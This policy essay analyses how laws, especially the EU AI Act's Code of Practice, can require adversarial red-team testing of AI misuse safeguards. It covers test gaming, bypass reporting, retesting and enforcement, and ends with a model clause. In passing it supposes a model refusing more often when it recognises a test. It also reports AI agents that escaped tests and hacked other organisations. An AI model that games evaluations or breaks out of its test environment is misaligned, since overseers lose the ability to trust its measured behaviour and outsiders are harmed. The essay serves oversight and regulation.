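Limits on car emissions are outcome-based. The law sets a maximum amount of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the manufacturer decides how to stay below it. Regulators used to measure emissions with a published laboratory test, in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to use their full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

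Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The emissions limit was reasonable, but Volkswagen knew exactly how and when regulators would measure emissions. The EU later added road tests to its approval procedure.

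The provider in the invented case could cheat in much the same way. If it knew which accounts the testers used, it could tighten the filters for those accounts and relax them after four weeks. That would be fraud, but tuning the filters to the 50 test tasks might be legal and would distort the result in the same direction. An AI model could also distort the result without being told to, by refusing more often when it recognises a test. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to minimise the risk that models deceive evaluators.

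A regulator could check the result of an announced test by sending attackers to the live website through ordinary accounts, on dates the provider doesn't know. If they succeeded much more often than the announced teams had, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the earlier result. The regulator could still publish the attackers' budget and the result needed to pass, so that the provider knows what it has to achieve, but it should keep the tasks and attacks secret.

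### When the company designs its own test

American state laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework are process-based, and they avoid Volkswagen's problem because they set no common test. But the frameworks may not contain enough to show that safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

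The standard was demanding, but companies could have met much of it. A company that matched the best commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

To show that a safeguard is sufficient, a company must state how much risk it will accept and how well the safeguard must perform to stay within that limit. Every company scored under 25% on defining acceptable risk. Many promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry. On this evidence, the frameworks do little to show that safeguards are sufficient.

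The scores measure whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, whether the company kept it, or how safe the company is. A company that tests its safeguards thoroughly but writes little about it could score low. The benchmark also came from SaferAI's own earlier work. The researchers assessed these frameworks before California's law took effect, so companies may have improved them since. Still, a regulator that relies on published plans needs them to be specific, and these mostly weren't.

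Suppose a law requires the provider in the invented case to show only that its safeguards are "sufficiently robust". The provider writes a plan to run 500 published jailbreak prompts, finds that five of them work, and reports that its safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks. The report is true, and the provider has followed its plan, but an adaptive team might have found a full bypass on the second day. An audit like the one Illinois requires might not reveal this.

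This can happen without intent to deceive, as it did with the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. A company that plans to launch next week has another reason to stop looking.

### Default methods with a way out

Some rules prescribe a method but let companies replace it with an equally effective one. For security against theft, Measure 6.2 of the Code does this by giving an objective and a default measure for each kind of protection. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights in storage and transport, and the default is encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. A provider whose computers work differently can use another method that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the choice in its Model Report.

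The Code has no such arrangement for safeguards against misuse. It lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples but sets no default test for any of them, so a provider that proposes an unusual test has no default test to match.

The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card data, and card companies enforce it mainly through contracts. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, a business can meet most requirements through either a "defined" or a "customised" approach. Under the defined approach, it does what the requirement prescribes and an assessor follows a set testing procedure. Under the customised approach, it can choose how to meet the stated objective, but it must document its method, analyse the risks and show that the method works. The assessor must then design a suitable test.

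The customised approach is more work for both sides, and businesses that assess themselves can't use it. This restriction is sensible because a company that designs its own method shouldn't also be its only judge. The standard requires penetration tests, in which people try to break into the business's systems, at least once a year. So even a highly prescriptive standard can require a human attacker without specifying what the attacker does.

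A rule for AI safeguards could borrow this structure. By default, it might require three independent teams to test the safeguards for 20 business days. A provider could use automated attackers instead if they found at least as many planted weaknesses as human teams had found in comparable systems. If the human teams usually found eight out of ten, the automated attackers would have to find at least eight. Ten weaknesses allow only a rough comparison, so the regulator would want more before accepting a much cheaper test. But the provider would have a definite standard to meet, unlike under a rule that only requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust".

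### Why the Code has no pass mark

The Code was originally going to include key performance indicators (KPIs), set measures for checking whether a company has met a commitment, but its drafters removed them in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) sharpened the reporting commitments instead and advised readers not to expect KPIs in the final version.

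The Code's drafters did not directly explain the decision, but their drafting principles suggest why they made it. They wanted measures that would resist misunderstanding and circumvention, partly by avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". They also wanted the text to keep up with the technology by referring to sources that change, such as incident databases, standards and official guidance. They were also trying to simplify the Code after receiving 336 submissions on the previous draft. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, was a vice-chair, and the result resembles that chapter's advice to keep testing requirements abstract.

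The drafters had good reason to avoid a number such as a maximum attack success rate, because a provider can lower the rate by adding weak attacks. But the final Code still contains numbers that are harder to distort. It gives 20 business days as an example of the time allowed for testing, and it requires companies to review at least every six months who can access unreleased weights. A minimum attack budget would also be harder to distort, because a provider could waste the hours but couldn't improve the figure by adding easy attacks. The drafters could therefore have required a minimum budget without setting a number for the result.

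### What "at least state-of-the-art" secures

The Code relies heavily on the phrase "at least state-of-the-art" instead of a pass mark. This keeps the duty current without an amendment. When researchers publish a better way to attack safeguards, a provider can't defend an older method just because its competitors still use it. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, a less advanced method is normally acceptable only if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Providers must also record why they chose a method and show that record to the AI Office on request, so the office can ask for reasons even if it has no better method to propose.

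But the Code doesn't settle who decides what counts as state of the art when experts disagree, or which date's state of the art applies. If a provider finishes its tests in January, somebody publishes a new attack in March and the provider releases its model in April, the AI Office could argue that the tests were out of date. The provider could reply that, by that standard, it could never finish testing.

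Some of the best methods are also secret. For example, a small competitor can't use OpenAI's own attacker model. Requiring the competitor to match that model would be unfair, but a standard limited to public methods would fall short of the forefront of research, which the Code calls for.

For safeguard tests, the phrase also applies to the techniques used, not the effort put into them, so a provider could satisfy it by running the best attack program for only an afternoon. The Code separately requires adequate time and computing power, but what counts as "adequate" is again open to dispute.

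The AI Office could resolve much of this with guidance. Twice a year, it could publish a list of public attack methods that it expects providers to use, with a cut-off date and a minimum number of hours. Providers would probably treat the list as all they had to do. The words "at least" would give the office a basis to object, particularly if a provider knew of a stronger attack and left it out.

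### Comparing the forms

| | Certainty | Ageing | Gaming | Cost to smaller firms | Demands on the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | High | Fast, unless somebody keeps revising the method | Provider trains for the known test | Low for question banks, high for teams of attackers | Experts to write and revise the rule; checking is easy |
| Outcome-based | The target is clear, but the provider may not know if it will pass | Slow, if the attacker's tools are kept current | Provider tunes the product to the measurement | Free choice of safeguard, but proof is expensive | Experts who can measure the outcome |
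| Process-based | Low until the provider has written a plan | Slow on paper, but plans go out of date | Provider promises little or chooses a weak test | Mostly staff time and legal advice | Experts who can judge a plan |
| Default with alternatives | High for providers that use the default | The default ages, but providers can adopt better methods | Provider presents a weaker test as equivalent | The default saves design work | Experts to judge each alternative |

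For safeguard tests, a default with alternatives seems the best of these, provided that the regulator can also make its own unannounced attacks. It gives most providers a clear target and leaves room for better methods. A regulator could realistically study every provider's plan in detail, since the Code's drafters expected perhaps 5 to 15 providers and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading American laboratories. The approach would be a poor choice for an industry with thousands of companies, because the regulator would have to examine too many alternatives.

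Every form of requirement is harder on smaller companies. The three-team test costs a start-up as much as a large provider, and the institute warns that mandatory evaluations and audits could act as an entry fee for companies trying to reach the most advanced tier. The Code lets smaller signatories submit less detailed reports, which saves them some work without weakening the attack. Shortening the attack would be a worse concession, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous. Public funding for the testers would help small companies without lowering the standard.

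### What to put in the statute

Each of the six decisions involved in writing a testing requirement belongs partly in statute and partly in guidance. The statute should contain the parts that should stay the same for years or that a regulator needs legal power to enforce, with the parts that depend on current attack tools left to guidance.

| Decision | In the statute | In guidance |
|---|---|---|
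| The claim | The harms that safeguards must prevent, in the product that users get | The test tasks |
| The adversary | A duty to specify skill, knowledge, access, tools, budget and freedom to adapt | The hours, money and tools |
| Testers and access | Independence, and access that the provider can't withdraw | Qualifications and number of teams |
| The passing result | A full bypass within the attacker's reach is a failure | The share of tasks that makes a bypass "full", and the safety margin |
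| How much to prescribe | A duty to use the default test or justify an equivalent | The default test |
| What follows | Who can delay or stop a release | How to report and repair a failure |

There are serious objections to this division. The numbers largely determine how strict the law is, since a safeguard that resists 20 hours of attack may fail well before 200. A legislature that leaves them to guidance therefore lets officials decide how much risk the public should bear. A new government could then weaken the test in a few weeks without a vote.

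Companies could weaken it too. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body which updates its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party, which in this field is usually a large AI company. The institute wants public consultation on changes to binding requirements, with reasons given for each change. Guidance normally involves less consultation and explanation. Because it isn't binding, a provider could also argue that 50 hours were enough.

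A testing law could also be unenforceable for years if it left the definition of the attacker for later. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the institute points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Schuett and colleagues might instead object that even the requirements in the statutory column are too specific for such a young field. A legislature could, for example, require independent testers before enough of them exist, and would then need years to correct the mistake.

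Most of these problems become smaller if a binding implementing regulation sets the minimum numbers instead. The statute could also include starting values, perhaps 200 hours and €10,000 in the invented case, that apply until the regulator replaces them. The regulator could raise or lower them after public consultation and would publish its reasons. Guidance would cover only the details of the test. The starting values would be partly guesswork, but providers would have a defined attacker to test against from the day the law took effect.

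## Acting on the result and keeping the test current

If a rule requires a test but no response to the result, a provider can find a full bypass of its safeguards, file the report and release the model the same week. The rule has to specify whom the provider must tell, how fast it must act, whether it must delay the release and who checks the fix.

### After testers find a bypass

The provider should tell the regulator about the broken filter within days. It should also warn any business that has built the model into a product, because that business may be relying on the filter. Other providers may have the same weakness, but they need to know only the general technique.

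The Code (Samwald et al.) sets deadlines for reporting harm but none for reporting a bypass. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. If a red team gets past every filter and nobody is hurt, that is at most a "near miss", which can oblige the provider to update its Model Report, but only "within a reasonable amount of time". A drafter could apply the two-day deadline to bypasses as well.

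A short deadline would be better for containment than for repairs, because engineers who rush a repair will probably block only the reported attack. Within a day or so, a provider that hosts its model can restrict answers about dangerous biology to vetted users, and it can keep the restriction until the repaired safeguard passes a new test. In the meantime, the model will wrongly refuse legitimate questions from medical students, which gives the provider a commercial reason to finish the repair.

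If testers find the bypass before release, the provider should delay the release. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory must hold back the release even if it only foresees that the risk will soon become unacceptable. But the provider makes that judgement, so a rule should specify which bypasses stop a release.

### Why a repair needs new attacks

Suppose a bypass works in 30 wordings, and the provider's engineers train the filter only on the one in the report. That wording will fail every time it is retested, but the other 29 may still work. OpenAI's fix for its own jailbreak had the same limitation. A fix can also create a new weakness elsewhere or increase wrongful refusals.

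A retest should repeat the reported attack and then try others. The testers who found the bypass understand the weakness best, so they should spend a few days looking for variants. A new team that hasn't read their report should also attack the repaired safeguard, because the first team may keep returning to its own idea.

The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many bypasses remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 8 bypasses, another finds 6, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The teams have found 10 of them, so about 2 remain. If only one bypass appears on both lists, the estimated total is 48, of which the teams have found 13. A provider that repaired all 13 would still have a weak safeguard, with about 35 bypasses left. Both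 estimates are probably too low, because the method assumes that every bypass is equally easy to find.

### When a passing result expires

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a provider to update its Model Report when something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. It lists examples, which cover most of the events that should trigger a new safeguard test:

| Event | Does the Code call for an update? | What a testing rule could require |
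|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Yes, including when the gain comes from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer | A full test |
| Changed safeguard | Not among the examples, though the general wording could cover it | Known attacks after every change; adaptive attacks on any new or relaxed filter |
| New kind of attack | Yes, if it undermines earlier tests or materially improves testing methods | A test with the new attack |
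| Incident | Yes, for a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one | An attack on the safeguard that failed, in every product that uses it |
| Elapsed time | Every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions | A full test, even if the product hasn't changed |

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the provider must finish a full risk assessment before it releases the change. The rule is strong, but a provider that retrains its filters every day couldn't run a 1,920-hour test each time. It could instead run known attacks daily and a short adaptive test monthly, which would catch a gradual decline that no single change explains.

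One exception to the six-month update is badly suited to safeguards. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and possible uses haven't changed since the last one, even though attackers' tools may have improved a great deal in that time. The provider would still have to respond to a new attack that materially undermined its case, but it can only do so if it notices the attack.

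### What the Model Report tells the AI Office, and when

A Model Report should give an inspector much of what they need to judge a safeguard test. Under Measure 7.1, the provider lists the topics the model should refuse, supplies the system prompt, and describes how safeguards differ between versions. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The provider attaches the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, or justifies using no outside evaluators. It also describes any safeguards it plans to add in the next six months and developments that could make safeguards less effective, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

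The timing is less helpful, because the AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release and so has no guaranteed time to read it beforehand. If the office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The provider must still send an interim report without delay, but this contains only the provider's justification for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. The office therefore might not see the red team's results until three weeks after release.

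Updates have to reach the office within five business days of the provider's internal approval. Each one includes a log of what changed and why, so an inspector can see whether the provider relaxed a filter between versions.

### Could a weakened safeguard escape testing?

A provider whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can skip outside evaluators before release. It also need not give researchers access afterwards, send six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report. To qualify, the provider must meet the conditions on benchmark scores and known differences, and must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.

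A provider that deliberately switched off a filter would fail the condition on known differences, but an accidental weakness could go unnoticed because the benchmarks mainly compare what the models can do. Suppose the provider in the invented case replaces its output filter with a cheaper one that has an undiscovered flaw. Its benchmark scores stay the same because the underlying model hasn't changed. The provider knows of no increase in risk, and Samwald and colleagues require only that it allow a wide margin for uncertainty.

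Even with the exemption, the provider would have to assess the new filter under adversarial pressure before release. But no outsider would have to attack it, before or after release, and the provider's staff would be checking their own work.

The reference model may be a weak standard too. A model that predates the Code qualifies even if nobody tested its safeguards properly, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A drafter could fix most of this by adding the condition that an outside team attacks both models' safeguards for, say, a week and has no more success against the new one.

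### Researchers after release

For models that don't qualify for the exemption, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release. Evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may use the evaluators' results to assess and reduce risk, but may not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission. That restriction protects researchers' test questions, but it could also slow fixes for the problems they find.

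Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation", so they can't sue researchers or block their accounts for finding or publishing a flaw. In return, researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure.

It is unclear whether this promise protects someone who buys a subscription and tests the model. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one without ties to the provider, which would include such a person, but the promise appears in a passage about people the provider has selected. The broader reading fits the Code's purpose better, since many bypasses come from people nobody selected. The AI Office could confirm that reading in guidance.

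The provider can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The Code allows a longer delay, with no maximum, if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Publishing a working way to get help with a biological weapon would nearly always do that, so the exception could apply to most of the bypasses that matter here.

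### Weighing publication against the risk

Publishing a bypass puts pressure on the provider to fix it and lets other researchers check the fix. It also warns customers and may alert other companies to a similar weakness. But it also lets unskilled people copy the bypass.

The provider of a hosted model can repair it for everyone at once, while the owner of a phone may never install an update. Publishing the details of an attack after the repair should therefore do less harm than it would for ordinary software, as long as the repair holds. The details should stay secret until a new team has tested the repair. The provider of a downloadable model can't repair every copy, so the case for withholding the attack method permanently is much stronger.

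Other providers rarely need the exact text of an attack, since the inputs that Jain and colleagues replayed seldom worked on other models.

A rule could let researchers publish, after 30 business days, that a bypass exists, how long it took to find, how many tasks it affected and whether the repair passed a retest. The regulator would hold the working method and decide whether anyone could publish it. Without such a rule, a provider could cite public safety to hide an embarrassing result.

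### The EU's enforcement steps

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If those don't resolve its concerns, it can use formal powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence.

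The office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, and the provider must grant access. It can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If a safeguard failed a test, such a commitment could set a date for repairing it and name an outside team to retest it.

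In urgent cases, the European Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5 of its July regulation allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding, one based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. That finding would be easier to make against a provider that never attacked its safeguards than against one that tested them well, reported a bypass promptly and started repairs. For the second provider, the power to require measures against a serious risk would probably be more suitable.

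Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can also reopen a case it closed based on incomplete or misleading information, which should discourage providers from leaving out failed tests.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below €500 million in turnover, the €15 million limit applies, so a smaller company could lose more than 3% of its turnover. In the invented case, a provider that skipped the €288,000 test and faced a 2% chance of a €15 million fine would have an expected loss of €300,000, so testing would be cheaper.

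### What the AI Office has done so far

The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at over 40, citing a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports.

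The three teams in the hypothetical case together have 12 members, equal to nearly a third of the safety unit's staff. The office can appoint outside experts, but its own staff still have to choose them, supervise them and judge their results.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30. The office also opened a whistleblower tool, which could help with safeguard tests because an employee may know that managers stopped a red team early even if the final report doesn't show it.

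The first serious cases concern AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU AI Office then asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use, according to a statement by Virkkunen in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises follow-up questions about how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

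Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal basis is uncertain because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and both incidents happened during tests. Even a successful case might therefore do little to settle how hard a provider must attack its own filters. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, asked for more capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Verifying claims about safeguards would require people who can break those safeguards.

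### A model clause

For the invented case, the choices about the claim, the attacker, the testers and the passing result could produce a clause like this:

> The provider's safeguards must deny help with a biological weapon to an attacker who has no specialist training, uses ordinary accounts, published methods and any public tool, may change approach at any time, and spends up to 200 hours and €10,000. Before release, three independent teams that know how the safeguards work must each attack the finished product for 20 business days. The provider may not withdraw the teams' access, but it may replace this test with another method that it shows to be equally effective. If the attacker described above could get repeatable help with 45 of the regulator's 50 secret tasks, the provider must withhold or suspend the model. If the attacker could get such help with five, the provider must restrict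 the affected subject. Either measure must last until new testers have attacked the repaired safeguards and the regulator accepts the result. The provider must justify a safety margin, which the regulator may reject. The provider must also register every test beforehand, report every result, and report any bypass within two days. A more capable model, a changed safeguard, a new kind of attack, a serious incident or the passing of six months requires a new test, in proportion to the change. The regulator may test without notice and revise these numbers after public consultation.

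Without the lower threshold of five tasks, a method that opened 44 tasks would have no consequences. The exact number is a judgement, and biologists should help set it. Under paragraph 6, testing should be proportionate, so that a small filter update doesn't require three teams.

### Judging a submission

The provider now submits its results. No team found a full bypass, but one got repeatable help with 6 of the 50 tasks after 210 person-hours. The provider argues that it has passed, since 6 is far below 45 and 210 hours is more than 200.

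It is literally right, but the margin is only 5%. If attack tools improve at a steady rate that halves the time needed each year, 210 hours will fall to 200 in about 26 days. The provider's earlier red teams also overestimated the time to a bypass by a factor of two. The same error here would make the true figure 105 hours.

The provider's best counterargument is that its testers knew how the filters worked, while the attacker described in the clause has only public information, so a non-expert would probably need longer. But nobody has measured how much longer, and the testers may not have used their inside knowledge to find this bypass.

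The 210 hours is how long one team happened to take, not a minimum. The other two teams each worked 640 hours without finding anything similar, so there was one success in 640 + 640 + 210 = 1,490 hours. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, a similar team would succeed within 200 hours about 13% of the time (1 − e^(−200/1,490)). With only one success, the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 47%. A single non-expert should do worse than these skilled teams, but the provider has many users who could try.

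An inspector should ask for more before deciding:

- Which six tasks were they? Six consecutive steps towards a weapon would be much worse than six scattered facts.
- What did the team do with its remaining 430 hours, and did the bypass spread to more tasks? If the team stopped, who decided that?
- Which inside information did the team use? A new team without it could try to find the same bypass.
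- How long do untrained people take to use the written method, and do they get the same help?
- Did the attack cost less than €10,000, and would account monitoring have stopped it?
- How many planted weaknesses did the other two teams find? If they found few, their clean results add little.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers aren't compelled to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. That isn't quite true for signatories of the Code, who must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, though the office has to know to ask.

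The regulator would find it hard to defend either approving the release immediately or rejecting the model outright. The provider's own record suggests that the margin is too small. But no team came near a full bypass, and if the regulator rejected the model, the provider could fairly complain that the regulator had changed the threshold after seeing the result.

The inspector could reasonably reject the 5% margin under paragraph 4 and delay the release for a repair and a retest by one new team, at about €96,000 in labour. The inspector could also reasonably allow the release now and limit answers on the affected biology to vetted users until the retest is complete. The second option is better if the restriction itself withstands attack, because most users get the product and the public's safety doesn't depend on a margin of ten hours. If untrained people can use the written method in an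 afternoon, the inspector should insist on a repair whatever the answers to the other questions are, because somebody could publish the method.
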